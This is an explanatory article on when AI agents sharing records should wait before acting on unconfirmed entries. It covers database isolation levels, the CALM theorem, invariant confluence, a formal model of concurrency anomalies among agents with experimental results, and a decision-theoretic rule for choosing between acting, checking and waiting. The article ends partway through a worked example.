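# When AI agents should wait before acting on unconfirmed shared records

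## Shared records, confirmation and the two kinds of conflict

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can run a command, edit a file or change a row in a database. Developers now routinely run several agents at once on the same material. *Shared state* is anything that more than one agent can read and change, such as a code repository, a table, a store of notes or the settings of a cloud service. These agents rely on one another's records, and a record often becomes readable before anything has confirmed it. An agent that acts on the record immediately saves time, but the record may later be withdrawn by its writer or may have been false from the start. Database engineers have studied a version of this problem since the 1970s. Their theory deals well with conflicts that show up in the order of reads and writes, but is much less useful for conflicts in what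 the records mean.

Suppose agent A copies a database table of customer orders and then writes "copy complete and checked" in a shared log. Agent B reads that record and could start either of two jobs on the same evidence. It could draft a sales report from the copy. If the copy proves faulty, B can discard the draft and write another, which takes a few minutes and some tokens (the units of text by which model providers charge). B could instead delete the original table to free up storage. If the copy then proves faulty, the orders are lost.

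### Two meanings of "confirmed"

*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) traces the idea of a final write to contract law, where the parties negotiate and then a signature binds them. A *transaction* is a group of actions that together take a system from one consistent state to another. It either *commits*, and all its effects persist, or aborts, and a *rollback* removes whatever it had written. A state is consistent if every *invariant* holds, meaning every condition that must be true in all states of the system. For the orders table, the invariant that matters is that at least one intact copy exists.

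"Confirmed" can mean that A's record has committed or that the copy is complete, and B could be waiting for either. A commit only means that the system now treats the record as final and shows it to others as final. If A's check only counted rows, and the copy has the right number of rows but a garbled column of amounts, the record "Copy complete and checked" can commit even though it is false. The database can also discard a true record, for example if A makes a perfect copy and writes the record but the connection drops before the commit.

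A false record is hard to correct once it has committed. According to Gray, only a further transaction can alter the effects of a committed one. A firm that has underpaid someone, for example, makes another payment. He called this a compensating transaction, and *compensation* now means any later action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. Compensation does not help those who read the record before the correction. Gray mentions a design by Davies and Bjork that tracked which transactions had used which values, so that a correction could reach all of them. The bookkeeping and expected slowness deterred most people from using it.

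### Dirty reads, stale reads and lost updates

A *dirty read* is a read of another agent's write before it has committed.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes "copy complete and checked", no commit yet | |
| 2 | | Reads the record |
| 3 | | Deletes the original |
| 4 | Finds an error in the copy and rolls back | |

*A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) describes what B read as data that "never really existed". Gray also pointed out that rolling back A's work requires undoing B's, and B may already have committed. His solution was to hide a transaction's updates from other transactions until it commits.

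A dirty read can do harm even if the writer never withdraws the write. Berenson and colleagues give an example with two bank balances of 50 each. One transaction is moving 40 from the first account to the second. Between its two writes, another transaction adds up the balances and gets 10 + 50 = 60, although the bank holds 100 throughout. Both transactions commit, but the sum is wrong because the second transaction read the balances halfway through the transfer.

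A *stale read* is reliance on a value that has changed since the agent read it.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Reads "copy complete and checked", committed and true |
| 2 | Wipes the copy to start afresh with new orders, changes the record to "copy in progress", commits | |
| 3 | | Deletes the original |

Waiting for the commit would not have helped B here, because the record had been committed long before. B needed to read it again just before deleting, or to keep A from changing it between the read and the deletion. Database textbooks usually illustrate the problem with a *non-repeatable read*, where a transaction reads an item twice and gets two answers, but B can go wrong after reading only once.

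In a *lost update*, one agent's write silently overwrites another's. Suppose A and B split the copying and keep a shared count of rows.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads "100 rows copied" | |
| 2 | | Reads "100 rows copied" |
| 3 | | Adds its 20, writes 120, commits |
| 4 | Adds its 30, writes 130, commits | |

The count should be 150, but B's twenty rows are missing from it. These figures come from Berenson and colleagues. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on concurrency among agents, describes the same problem with code. Two agents improve different functions in one file, both starting from the same version, and whichever saves last erases the other's work.

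### Serializability and the levels below it

All three timelines go wrong because the agents' steps interleave. A run is *serializable* if it is equivalent to running the transactions one at a time in some order. Berenson and colleagues define two actions as conflicting if they belong to different transactions, touch the same item and include at least one write. In the usual test, each conflicting pair gets an arrow from the transaction that acted earlier to the one that acted later. If the arrows never form a circle, the run is serializable. In the lost update, A read the count before B wrote it, which gives an arrow from A to B. B wrote it before A did, which gives an arrow from B to A, so no one-at-a-time order fits both.

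*On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) explains why serializability is useful. It treats each transaction as a function T that turns one state of the data, d, into another. A concurrent run of three transactions is correct if its end state equals T₁(T₂(T₃(d))) or the result of applying the functions in some other order. If each function preserves an invariant on its own, any sequence of them does too, so the database can protect invariants that nobody has specified to it. But if B deletes the original because of a false record, B's transaction breaks the invariant on its own, even when transactions run one at a time, and serializability can't prevent that.

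Full serializability restricts how much can run in parallel, so databases also offer weaker settings, called isolation levels. The table below compares the four standard levels, as corrected by Berenson and colleagues. According to the PostgreSQL database manual, a *phantom* (last column) occurs when a transaction repeats a search and finds that another transaction's commit has changed the set of matching rows.

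| Level | Dirty read | Non-repeatable read | Lost update | Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read uncommitted | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Read committed | prevented | possible | possible | possible |
| Repeatable read | prevented | prevented | prevented | possible |
| Serializable | prevented | prevented | prevented | prevented |

Some systems also offer snapshot isolation, where a transaction reads the committed data as it stood when the transaction began. This prevents lost updates but allows an anomaly called write skew. A rule that agents must never act on uncommitted records amounts only to "read committed", the second-weakest level in the table.

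### Locks and optimistic control

*Locking* reserves a record so that others must wait. A shared lock allows any number of readers, while an exclusive lock, needed for writing, blocks all other transactions. Under *two-phase locking*, a transaction takes no new lock once it has released one, which guarantees serializability. In practice, it usually keeps all its locks until it commits. In the stale-read timeline, B would hold a shared lock on A's record from step 1, and A could not change the record until B had finished.

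However, a lock prevents changes to a record without ensuring that the record is true. If A has just discovered that the copy is faulty and tries to correct the record, B's lock blocks the correction until the deletion is done.

Locking can also produce deadlock, in which two transactions each wait for the other and the system has to abort one of them. Gray reported that about one transaction in a thousand had to wait, and that deadlocks were rarer still. He also warned that the deadlock rate seems to rise with the square of the number of transactions running at once and with the fourth power of their size, which looks more important now than it did then. On that estimate, transactions that touch twice as many records deadlock sixteen times as often.

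Kung and Robinson assumed instead that conflicts are rare. If two processes each pick one of *n* items at random, they collide about once in *n* transactions, so locking every time is wasteful. Under their *optimistic concurrency control*, a transaction reads freely and makes its changes on private copies, while the system keeps a list of everything it has read, called its *read set*. Before making the changes public, the system validates the transaction by comparing its read set with the writes of every transaction that has committed since it started. If they overlap, the transaction discards its copies and starts again. If a transaction keeps failing, Kung and Robinson let it run once with all other commits blocked, which amounts to locking the whole database.

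B could draft its report this way, keeping the draft private and starting over if A's record has changed by the time B is ready to publish. But the method only works where writes can be kept in a private copy until validation.

### Conflicts in what the records mean

Locks and read sets refer to records by name, such as a particular row or file. A *data conflict* is a clash that can be identified from which records the agents read and wrote, and in what order, so software can detect it without understanding the content. A *semantic conflict* is a clash in meaning, where each write is acceptable alone but together they contradict each other or break a requirement.

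Semantic conflict is hard to define precisely. Earlier drafts of *S-Bus* (2026), a proposal for coordinating agents that share text, said that a race between agents had occurred if the final state fell outside every "valid goal trajectory". Reviewers objected that this was circular, since there is no agreed test for such a trajectory when the state is ordinary language. The published definition is purely structural and leaves the coherence of the final text as a separate question for experiment. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) goes further, calling for isolation between agents to cover semantic dependencies as well as conflicting data accesses. That seems the right goal, but it requires a way to detect those dependencies.

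Differently worded records can contradict each other without either being overwritten. Suppose a monitoring agent has noted elsewhere in the shared log that "the sales export stopped at row 40,000", and the sales export is A's copy under another name. B may never have opened that note, so it may be missing from B's read set. A serializable database will store both statements indefinitely. Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* that conflicts in agents' shared memory are often semantic, and that no existing framework detects or classifies such violations in practice. Their position paper reports no measurements, so "often" is a judgement.

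Separate writes can also break an invariant together, even when each is harmless alone. For example, if agent A deletes the copy because the original exists, while agent B deletes the original because the copy exists, neither is left. Serializable isolation would stop one of the deletions if the database had recorded that each agent read what the other deleted. So the line between the two kinds of conflict depends partly on how much the system records.

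Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, measured a case of this on a live cluster run by Kubernetes, a system for deploying software across many machines. A repair agent had to find every service running a faulty software image and restore the right one. A release agent had to set up a "canary", a small trial deployment, with the same image as an existing service. The repair agent listed the services before the canary existed, and the release agent read the image before the repair. The agents wrote to separate objects and both reported success, but the canary ended up on the faulty image. Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have given the canary the right image. The common precaution of giving agents separate objects to write to did not prevent the problem, because the error came from the timing of their reads.

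With code, the typical case is two changes that merge cleanly but fail when combined. Git, the standard tool for combining programmers' changes, compares lines of text, so it catches only clashes between lines. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. One agent removes an outdated argument from a core component, along with the attribute that stored its value. Another agent updates a different package, where a debugging path still reads that attribute. Both agents finish successfully, but the tests on the combined code fail. The second agent had waited for the first to finish before starting, but it had no check that the finished change was compatible with its own work.

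### When the writers are language-model agents

The airline and bank transactions that Gray had in mind lasted a second or two. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent's tool calls take milliseconds, but the agent may spend seconds or minutes reasoning between a read and the write that follows. Other agents can change the shared state several times in that gap. Whatever the agent has read also stays unchanged in its context, the text from which the model works. Lyu and colleagues note that the agent will treat the old value as current until it reads again or receives notice of the change.

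Agents also read widely. They search entire repositories and list everything in a cluster to orient themselves. Under locking, each of those reads locks a record, and if Gray's fourth-power estimate carries over even roughly, deadlock will no longer be rare. Under optimistic control, each read adds a chance of failing validation, usually for no good reason, such as another agent adding a line to a log file that the first agent happened to scan. The system also can't know in advance what an agent will read. Mraz and colleagues suggest recording everything that reaches the agent through its tools and task inputs, which is safe but will include much that played no part in the decision.

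A database loses almost nothing in a restart, but an agent that restarts discards minutes of paid reasoning and may reason differently the next time. Yang and colleagues conclude that neither locking nor optimistic control is better in general, and that the choice depends on how often agents collide and how much is lost by blocking compared with retrying.

Some effects lie outside any database. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a configuration command to a Kubernetes cluster. The command takes effect when it runs, and the agent has to see that effect before it can continue, so holding the command in a private copy doesn't help. It then matters whether anyone can undo or offset the effect afterwards. An action is *reversible* if the system can restore the state that held before it, as when B discards its draft. It is *compensatable* if it stays done but a later action can offset it, as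 when B has emailed the report and sends a correction. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) applies this principle to long jobs, splitting them into short transactions and using compensating transactions to amend a job that stops partway. An *irreversible* action can be neither undone nor offset. Gray used a single category, "real" actions, for those that nobody can undo once they are done. It includes both compensatable actions, like B's email, and irreversible ones. His examples were operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

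Deleting the original table is hard to classify as reversible or irreversible, because B can restore the table only if A's copy is intact. If the copy is faulty, B should not have deleted the table and cannot undo the deletion. B therefore has to judge whether the record is true before it can judge how careful to be.

Under Gray's rule for real actions, the system records an intended action and performs it only after the transaction commits. Together with his rule that uncommitted updates stay hidden, this would have saved the orders in the dirty-read timeline. Neither rule prevents the deletion if A's record is committed but false.

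## Proofs and formal models: which writes need waiting at all

Locks and validation apply to every shared record alike, so an agent's log entry gets the same protection as the deletion of a table, although the entry can hardly do harm by appearing early. Researchers in distributed systems have worked out which computations give the right result in whatever order messages arrive, and which need *coordination*, meaning that one process must wait to hear from another before continuing. The difference matters because coordination is slow. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, cite work in which some key-value stores (simple databases that look up a value by its name) spent 90% of their time waiting for coordination. A store designed to run without it was more than a hundred times faster.

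### Adding a note and concluding that nobody objects

Suppose several agents review A's copy of the orders table and write notes about it, some of them objections. The notes reach B after unpredictable delays, but B ends up with the same set whatever order they arrive in. B can report that an objection exists as soon as it sees one, because no later note will change that. But if B has seen no objection, it can't conclude that there is none, since one may still be on its way.

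The property that separates these conclusions is *monotonicity*. A program P takes a set of inputs and produces a set of outputs. It is monotonic if, for all sets of inputs S and T,

S ⊆ T implies P(S) ⊆ P(T),

so that further input can add outputs but never remove one. Let S be empty and let T contain one objection. A program that lists objections outputs nothing for S and one objection for T, which fits the definition. A program that outputs "no objection" whenever it finds none does so for S but not for T. Its output shrinks as its input grows, so it is not monotonic.

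According to the CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity"), a program can run consistently across several machines without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Hellerstein conjectured this in 2010, and Ameloot and colleagues later proved it. "Consistently" here means that the program produces the same outputs regardless of the order or grouping in which its inputs arrive, a property known as *confluence*. Nobody needs the latest value. If B's log is missing ten notes, whatever B has concluded by monotonic steps will still hold when they arrive.

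Hellerstein and Alvaro illustrate the theorem with two jobs in distributed systems. To detect deadlock, machines exchange lists of which transaction is waiting for which, and look for a cycle. Once a machine finds one, it can act immediately, because further information can only reveal more cycles. A garbage collector frees the memory of objects that nothing refers to. If a machine sees no reference to an object, another machine may still hold one, so it must check with all the others before freeing anything. B's deletion of the original table is the same type of decision as the garbage collector's.

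Proving that monotonic programs need no coordination is fairly easy, since they only accumulate results. The converse is harder to prove, because the proof has to rule out every scheme for avoiding coordination. Ameloot and colleagues count a program as coordinating if it must send messages under every possible placement of the data, even when one machine holds everything. The garbage collector meets this definition because a machine that holds all the references must still message the others to check that there are no more.

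The operators in a database query partly show whether it is monotonic. Filters, joins and intersections are monotonic. Set subtraction and conditions containing "for all" or "there is no" are not. Agents get their instructions in ordinary language, which can't be checked as mechanically, but "all", "none" and "only" are reasonable signs that an instruction isn't monotonic.

Designers can sometimes rework a step so that it becomes monotonic. In Amazon's shopping cart, several servers hold copies of the cart and may receive a customer's clicks in different orders. If each server keeps the added items and the deleted items as separate sets that only grow, the order of the clicks no longer matters. Checkout is still a problem, because a click that arrives after it is lost. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a remedy in which the checkout message carries a list of all earlier clicks, and a server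 holds the checkout until it has processed everything on the list. B's deletion could work the same way. If A's record named five checks that must report first, B would wait for those five notes, which is much easier than establishing that nobody anywhere objects. This method depends on the list being correct.

*A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) points out an exception to the theorem: if machines work in synchronous rounds and broadcast their messages, some non-monotonic programs also count as coordination-free. The exception is little help to agents, because machines that work in rounds already wait for one another at the end of each round. Li and Lee (2025), in *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency*, offer a separate proof of CALM for data whose copies accept writes independently and merge them later.

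### Complete CALM

The original theorem covers only programs with one correct output for each input. For a non-monotonic program, it shows that coordination is necessary somewhere but not what that coordination must achieve. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) addresses both gaps.

In this framework, the designer lists every output a system may produce for each input and defines when one output *extends* another, keeping everything stated in the earlier one. Hellerstein's example is an election with three voters and two candidates, a and b. After one vote for each, the system announces "no winner". If this means only that nobody has a majority yet, a later announcement that b has won extends it, so the system doesn't need to wait. But if "no winner" is meant as the final result, the third ballot could contradict it, so the system must first rule out that ballot, for instance by closing the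 polls.

The ballots are identical in both versions, so the need for coordination comes entirely from what the announcement claims. Similarly, B can write "no objection so far" in the log at any time, but it can write "no objection" only once something has closed the log to further objections. Cautious wording doesn't remove the need to wait before deleting the table, though, since deleting it treats the answer as final.

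Hellerstein calls a step like closing the polls a *commitment*, meaning an irrevocable decision that rules out an outcome not included in any of the remaining outcomes. This differs from a database transaction's commit, and a system may make a commitment long before it writes anything. Locks and voting protocols enforce commitments.

Some systems may give any of several answers to the same input. For these, Hellerstein replaces monotonicity with *lifted monotonicity*. Every answer that is acceptable now must have an extension that is acceptable after more input, and any answers that are acceptable for the same input must share an acceptable extension. Two agents that each report some routes through a network meet this condition, because their combined list is also an acceptable report. Two transactions that may run in either order fail it, because no answer extends both "A, then B" and "B,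 then A", so the system has to commit to one. Hellerstein proves that a system's runs can always be reconciled exactly when the condition holds.

According to Hellerstein, coordination usually becomes necessary when an output orders simultaneous events, picks a winner among competing values, or blocks an input that has not arrived yet. Agents do these things when they edit the same paragraph, claim a task from a shared list, or close a review.

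Not every agent has to wait. If only one agent may make a given choice, it can act alone because no other agent can make a conflicting choice. For example, a team could let only one agent delete tables. Conflicts become possible again when a choice involves two owners, because they may order the same two transactions in opposite ways. Another common design puts a log in front of a replicated database. The log fixes the order of commands, which requires agreement, and the copies of the database then execute them in that order. Further locks in the database would only add overhead.

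Hellerstein also applies the condition to isolation levels. A replicated database can provide "read committed" without coordination, even while a network failure separates its copies, but it cannot do so for any level that prevents lost updates. Agents can therefore follow a rule against acting on uncommitted records without coordinating, but two agents that may update the same count need some way to wait for each other. While working this out, Hellerstein found an error in a published algorithm for read committed. The algorithm assigned each transaction's timestamp at the start, so a transaction could read a version newer than itself and then overwrite it with one that counted as older. Assigning the timestamp at commit fixes the error.

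### Invariant confluence

Engineers tend to think more about conditions the data must satisfy, called invariants, than about outputs. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems* (Bailis et al., 2014) gives a test based on invariants. A set of transactions is *invariant confluent* for a given invariant if any two valid states that the transactions can reach separately will merge into a valid state. Formally, I(s₁ ∪ s₂) must hold for every such pair of states s₁ and s₂, where I is the invariant and s₁ ∪ s₂ contains every version found in either state. If the transactions pass this test, each agent can work on its own copy of the data, check the invariant there and merge later.

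The table applies the test to pairs of writes. The removals come from a payroll example by Bailis and colleagues.

| Writes by two agents | Invariant | Safe without coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| Each removes a user | User IDs are unique | Yes |
| Each removes a different user | At least one user exists | No |
| Each creates a user and chooses the ID | User IDs are unique | No |
| Each deletes a different copy of a table | At least one copy exists | No |

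In the third row, two agents might both find that ID 7 is free and give it to different employees. Each agent's state is valid, but the merged state has two employees with the same ID. Hellerstein proves that invariant confluence is a case of lifted monotonicity and lists three remedies: reserving IDs in advance, rejecting one of the new records, or weakening the rule that IDs must be unique.

The first two rows show that the same kind of write can be safe for one invariant and unsafe for another, so we can't tell whether a write needs to wait until someone states what must remain true. This is a weakness compared with serializability, which also protects invariants that nobody wrote down. If nobody tells the system that a copy of the orders must survive, the analysis will approve both deletions. Agents' work is full of such unstated requirements. In the Django example of Mraz and colleagues,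 one package depended on an attribute in another, and an analysis of stated invariants would have missed that dependency.

### Write skew

The last row of the table is an example of *write skew*, the anomaly that snapshot isolation allows. Two transactions read overlapping data, each writes to a different part of it, and together they break a condition that each had checked.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B |
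|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sees that the original and the copy exist | |
| 2 | | Sees that the original and the copy exist |
| 3 | Deletes the copy, commits | |
| 4 | | Deletes the original, commits |

Under snapshot isolation, the database checks whether two simultaneous transactions have written to the same record. A wrote only to the copy and B only to the original, so the database allows both deletions.

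The conflict is between one agent's reads and the other's writes. A read the original before B deleted it, and B read the copy before A deleted it, so the arrows in the serializability test form a cycle. A serializable database would therefore abort one of the transactions. Kung and Robinson's validation would also detect the conflict, because B's read set includes the copy that A just deleted.

But if B learned about the copy from a chat message, or from a query it ran earlier in a separate transaction, the read set at step 4 doesn't include the copy, and even a serializable database will allow both deletions. *S-Bus*, the proposal for agents that share text, tracks read sets for this purpose. Tracking reads is unnecessary if both agents must lower a shared count of surviving versions before they delete anything, because their writes then overlap and a check on writes alone is enough.

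### Khan's model of agents' operations

The theory so far doesn't account for a writer that spends a minute thinking between its read and its write. Khan, an independent researcher, adapts it to agents in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026). Each operation in the model has three phases. The agent first reads some values and the list of available tools. It then generates its planned writes and tool calls, and this generation may take seconds or minutes. Finally, it commits all its writes to the shared store at once.

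Khan defines four anomalies over logs of such operations. A model checker, a program that explores every possible state of a small system, produced a short trace for each anomaly.

| Anomaly | Definition | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | Another agent changes a value between an agent's read and its commit | Agent 2 reads an empty cell at time 0. Agent 1 writes a value there at time 1. Agent 2 commits at time 2. |
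| Phantom tool | An agent commits a call to a tool that has disappeared since it read the list | The agent sees tools 1 and 2 and plans to use tool 1. The system removes tool 1. The agent commits the call anyway. |
| Causal cascade | A surviving operation depends on one that has aborted | Operation 1 writes a value. Operation 2 reads it and commits. Operation 1 aborts, but operation 2 stays. |
| Tool-effect reordering | An operation's effects happen in a different order from the one intended | An agent issues a write to cell 1 and then one to cell 2. The write to cell 2 takes effect first. |

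Stale generation is a stale read followed by a write. In Khan's example, an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting a flight booking. The user changes the date to 21 June while the agent is drafting, and the agent books a flight for the 14th. A consistent snapshot doesn't prevent this, because the date was correct when the agent read it. The causal cascade is the anomaly most directly relevant to unconfirmed records, because it covers an agent that has built on something its writer later withdrew.

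The anomalies define a hierarchy of guarantees. Level L0 excludes none of them, L1 excludes stale generation, L2 also excludes causal cascades, L3 also excludes tool-effect reordering, and L4 excludes phantom tools as well. Khan chose this order from 24 possible ones on practical grounds, so the level numbers don't measure severity. An agent that mainly calls outside services might need protection against tool-effect reordering first.

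Each level comes with a mechanism:

- For L1, the system locks what an agent reads, or checks before the commit that it hasn't changed.
- For L2, it stores the full set of earlier operations on which each operation depends, directly or indirectly, and aborts the dependents when one of these aborts.
- For L3, it releases an effect only after all the effects issued before it have completed.
- For L4, it fixes the description of a tool when the agent reads it, and verifies before the commit that the tool still matches.

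Khan proved that these mechanisms exclude the anomalies, using Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. The proofs assume a few things, including that Rust's standard lock is correct. Khan ran the L1 and L2 mechanisms with live language models but tested L3 and L4 mainly against scripted schedules, so the proofs for these higher levels are further from practice. MemTX, a memory system for agents, also has machine-checked invariants.

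In the live test of L2, a planner wrote a plan, an executor read it and wrote a result, and a supervisor decided whether to retract the plan. Khan ran 200 sessions with each of three models. The supervisor retracted 44.5% of plans with Llama 3.2, 15.5% with GPT-4o-mini and none with Claude Haiku 4.5, for a total of 120 retractions. The executor's result remained after the plan was retracted in all 120 sessions without dependency tracking, and in none with it.

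That perfect score follows from the design, as Khan acknowledges, but the executor loses its work every time. Aborting also affects only the records. If the executor has already emailed a customer based on the plan, aborting its operation won't recall the email. Khan therefore argues that dependents must abort before they act on the outside world, but the model doesn't specify how long they should delay such actions.

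### When a stale value changes the outcome

Khan presents the framework as one for deterministic generation, in which the same reads always lead to the same writes. Language models seldom behave that way, but the proofs still hold because they concern the recorded sequence of reads and writes, however the model produced it. The assumption does matter when interpreting an alarm, because an agent that a detector shows worked from an old value might have written the same thing after seeing the new one.

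Khan tested how often a stale value changed an agent's decision by rerunning prompts with the fresh value in its place. In a controlled task where the agent assigned a priority to a support ticket, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. Results varied widely across three roles from more open-ended workflows. A reviewer assessing a shared document reached a different verdict in all 43 cases. An engineer who needed a ticket's priority, but could also read the ticket, made a different decision in 18 of 33 cases. An editor writing a definition from scratch did so in none of 100. In all these workflow cases, the stale value was an empty cell that another agent had not filled in yet. Another language model judged most of the free-text answers, and a human coder agreed with it on 59 of 60.

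So it seems wasteful to make an agent wait for every record it has read. The reviewer needed the current document and the editor didn't, but a read set lists both kinds of read without distinguishing them.

How often stale generation occurs depends heavily on the system's design. Khan built six workflows modeled on public templates for agent frameworks. Stale generation appeared in 90 of 100 sessions of the one workflow with a shared workspace, and in none of the 500 sessions of the other five. Khan also ran the detector on MAST, a public collection of 1,242 traces from multi-agent systems, and found no cases in the 600 traces that the software could parse. However, few of those traces contained a shared record that one agent read and another changed, so there was little opportunity for the problem to occur.

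### Faults in deer-flow, LangGraph and Letta

Khan did find other kinds of faults in software that people use. Deer-flow is an agent application from ByteDance, built on LangGraph, a framework in which developers arrange agents' steps as a graph. Users reported that a to-do list was visible during a run but vanished at the end. According to the project's regression test, a later step sent an update with an empty value for the list. LangGraph keeps the last value written by default, so the empty value replaced the list without an error. Khan reproduced the loss with two test items, and both were kept once the field had a *reducer*, a rule for combining old and new values. In deer-flow itself, that fix then conflicted with another component that had declared the same field with a different type.

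Khan classes this as a silent lost update, but waiting would not have prevented it. The later step ran after the list was complete and still erased it, and a rule for merging fixed the problem.

When two parallel steps write to the same field, LangGraph stops with an error unless the field has a reducer. Khan found 34 outside projects on GitHub with an issue or code change that mentioned this error. Writes that are lost without an error leave no message to search for, so nobody knows how many there are.

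The clearest case of tool-effect reordering involves ToolNode, the LangGraph component that executes a model's tool calls. If a model issues several calls in one turn, ToolNode starts them all together. Khan gave models five tools for creating a database, updating its structure, filling it, building a search index and sending live traffic to it. In all 30 trials, GPT-4o-mini issued multiple calls in one turn and in the correct order, but in 22 trials the effects happened in a different order. When the last call was the fastest, the system sent traffic to a database that did not exist yet. Claude Haiku 4.5 always issued one call per turn, and its effects were never reordered.

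Khan simulated the tools' delays, so the figure of 22 in 30 is not an estimate for real deployments. Worryingly for developers, the transcript listed the results in the intended order every time, so anyone reading it would have seen nothing wrong. Running the calls one after another removed the fault in all 33 multi-call turns the models had produced.

In Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, several agents can share a block of text. Khan asked four agents at once to read a shared plan and append their next step, and repeated this six times. Of the 24 additions, 18 disappeared. Adding items to a list is monotonic, so by the CALM theorem the four agents did not need to wait, but this holds only if the storage keeps every addition. Letta kept only the last writer's version of the block, so each addition became an overwrite.

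### The cost of prevention

Khan measured the overhead of excluding stale generation on three small workflows. Without protection, GPT-4o agents produced stale generation in 100% of sessions with an editor and a reviewer, 0% with a planner and an executor, and 33% in a three-agent pipeline for support tickets. The rates differ mostly because Khan designed the workflows to span that range. Locking eliminated stale generation in all three. Under snapshot isolation, it remained in 3% of ticket pipeline sessions, because snapshot isolation doesn't validate an agent that reads a record and passes on its decision without writing anything. Serializable validation checks those agents too.

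Validation cost about the same per session as no protection on both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Locking added little to the cost in two workflows, but in the ticket pipeline it raised the cost by 62% on GPT-4o and 124% on Claude. Khan concludes that prevention is far less expensive than people tend to assume.

In the editor–reviewer workflow, both methods discarded the reviewer's write in every session, after the model had generated it. The protected sessions used no more tokens, but they ended without the reviewer's contribution. Khan also reports that validation added about 8% to the tokens in the planner–executor workflow, in a comparison where Khan had set commits to fail at random 5% of the time.

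A later experiment gives a better idea of the price, because it counted the work that agents had to redo. In 155 paired sessions with GPT-4o-mini, up to 16 agents competed for the same cells, and the extra tokens under validation followed a straight line:

overhead ≈ 0.1% + 108% × abort rate.

If one commit in ten fails, the cost rises by about 11%, and if half fail, by about 54%, so each failure adds roughly one repeated generation. Locking hardly changed the number of tokens but made the agents queue, and Khan calculates that with 16 agents this multiplied the running time several-fold. Nobody has measured how often commits fail in deployed systems, so it isn't clear how much failures add to the cost there.

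### False records

Suppose A's record "copy complete and checked" is false. B reads the record, nobody changes or withdraws it, the deletion tool is still available, and B runs the deletion once. This history contains none of Khan's four anomalies, so it meets L4, the highest level, even though the orders are lost. Khan explicitly excludes such cases because a hallucinated write looks the same in the log as any other.

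Invariants help only if software can evaluate them. A database can easily check that at least one table of orders exists, but it is harder to check that the table is intact, and A's record is only A's claim about its condition.

Monotonic programs have trouble with false records because they never retract a conclusion. If B concludes from a note that an objection exists, and the objection turns out to be mistaken, B's conclusion remains. The system could let agents withdraw notes, as Amazon's cart lets shoppers delete items. All copies of the log would still converge, but the list of current notes (those added minus those withdrawn) would not be monotonic. Hellerstein points out that a reader of this type of data structure can see an item just before its deletion arrives. An agent that acts on a current note therefore faces the original problem again, because it would have to know that no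 withdrawal is on its way.

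## Decision models: act, check or wait

A's record can be false at any isolation level, so B has to decide what to do without knowing whether the copy is intact. Using decision theory, B assigns a loss to each possible mistake and picks the option with the lowest average loss. The same log entry can therefore be good enough for one job and too risky for another.

### Waiting for a certain answer

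A basic rule needs four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the record is wrong.
- θ (theta) is the loss if B acts and the record is wrong.
- κ (kappa) is the cost of not acting, such as the price of storing the original table for longer.
- *c* is the cost of waiting for an answer that is certain to be right.

Suppose that acting on a correct record costs nothing. Acting immediately then costs pθ on average, and declining costs κ. If B waits, it pays c, and then it acts if the record is right and declines if the record is wrong. That comes to c + pκ on average, as long as θ is larger than κ. (If θ is smaller, B would rather act even on a record it knew to be wrong, so it has nothing to wait for.)

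Waiting is therefore cheaper than acting when

p(θ − κ) > c,

because with probability p the answer lets B pay κ instead of θ. Waiting is cheaper than declining when

c < (1 − p)κ,

because with probability 1 − p the answer lets B go ahead and avoid κ.

Let p = 0.1, κ = 10 and c = 1, in dollars or any other unit. The second condition holds because 1 is less than 9. The first becomes 0.1 × (θ − 10) > 1, so waiting is worthwhile when θ is greater than 20.

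B's two jobs have the same κ and c but different values of θ. If B drafts the sales report from a faulty copy, it has to rewrite the draft, so we set θ to 5. Drafting immediately has an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the loss of 1 from the wait alone, so B should start. For the deletion, we set θ to 10,000, the assumed value of the orders. The expected loss is 1,000 for deleting immediately, 10 for declining and 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 for waiting, so B should wait.

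B can also apply the rule without classifying the deletion as reversible or irreversible. Because θ is the loss if the record is wrong, B can set θ to the full value of the orders.

Solving the rule for p shows that waiting beats acting when p is above c/(θ − κ), which is about one in 10,000 for the deletion. B therefore shouldn't delete immediately, even if the writer is very reliable. If p is above 90%, B should decline without waiting, because the answer will almost certainly rule out acting.

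If the only reliable checker is a person who replies tomorrow, c may exceed 9, and waiting then does more harm than it can prevent. B should then act if pθ is below κ, which here means θ below 100, and otherwise decline.

The value of waiting also depends on what B is waiting for. Suppose A withdraws 2% of its records before they commit, and 8% of the committed ones are false. A commit rules out only withdrawal. After the commit, the expected loss from deleting the table is still 0.08 × 10,000 = 800, so B would decline, as it would have before. B gains nothing by waiting for the commit unless it also learns something about the copy itself.

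### A check that can be wrong

Most checks an agent can run are fallible, such as having a second model look over the copy or a script compare a sample of rows. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) work out what to do in this case in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* In their example, an agent stored a customer's address sixty days ago. It can reasonably send printed documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable, even though the stored address is the same in both cases.

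Their Proposition 1 adds *r*, the probability that the check gives the right result, to the basic rule. They assume *r* is the same for true and false records. In this example, *r* is 0.9, the other numbers stay the same, and *c* is now the loss from running the check.

1. The check confirms the record with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and refutes it with probability 0.18.
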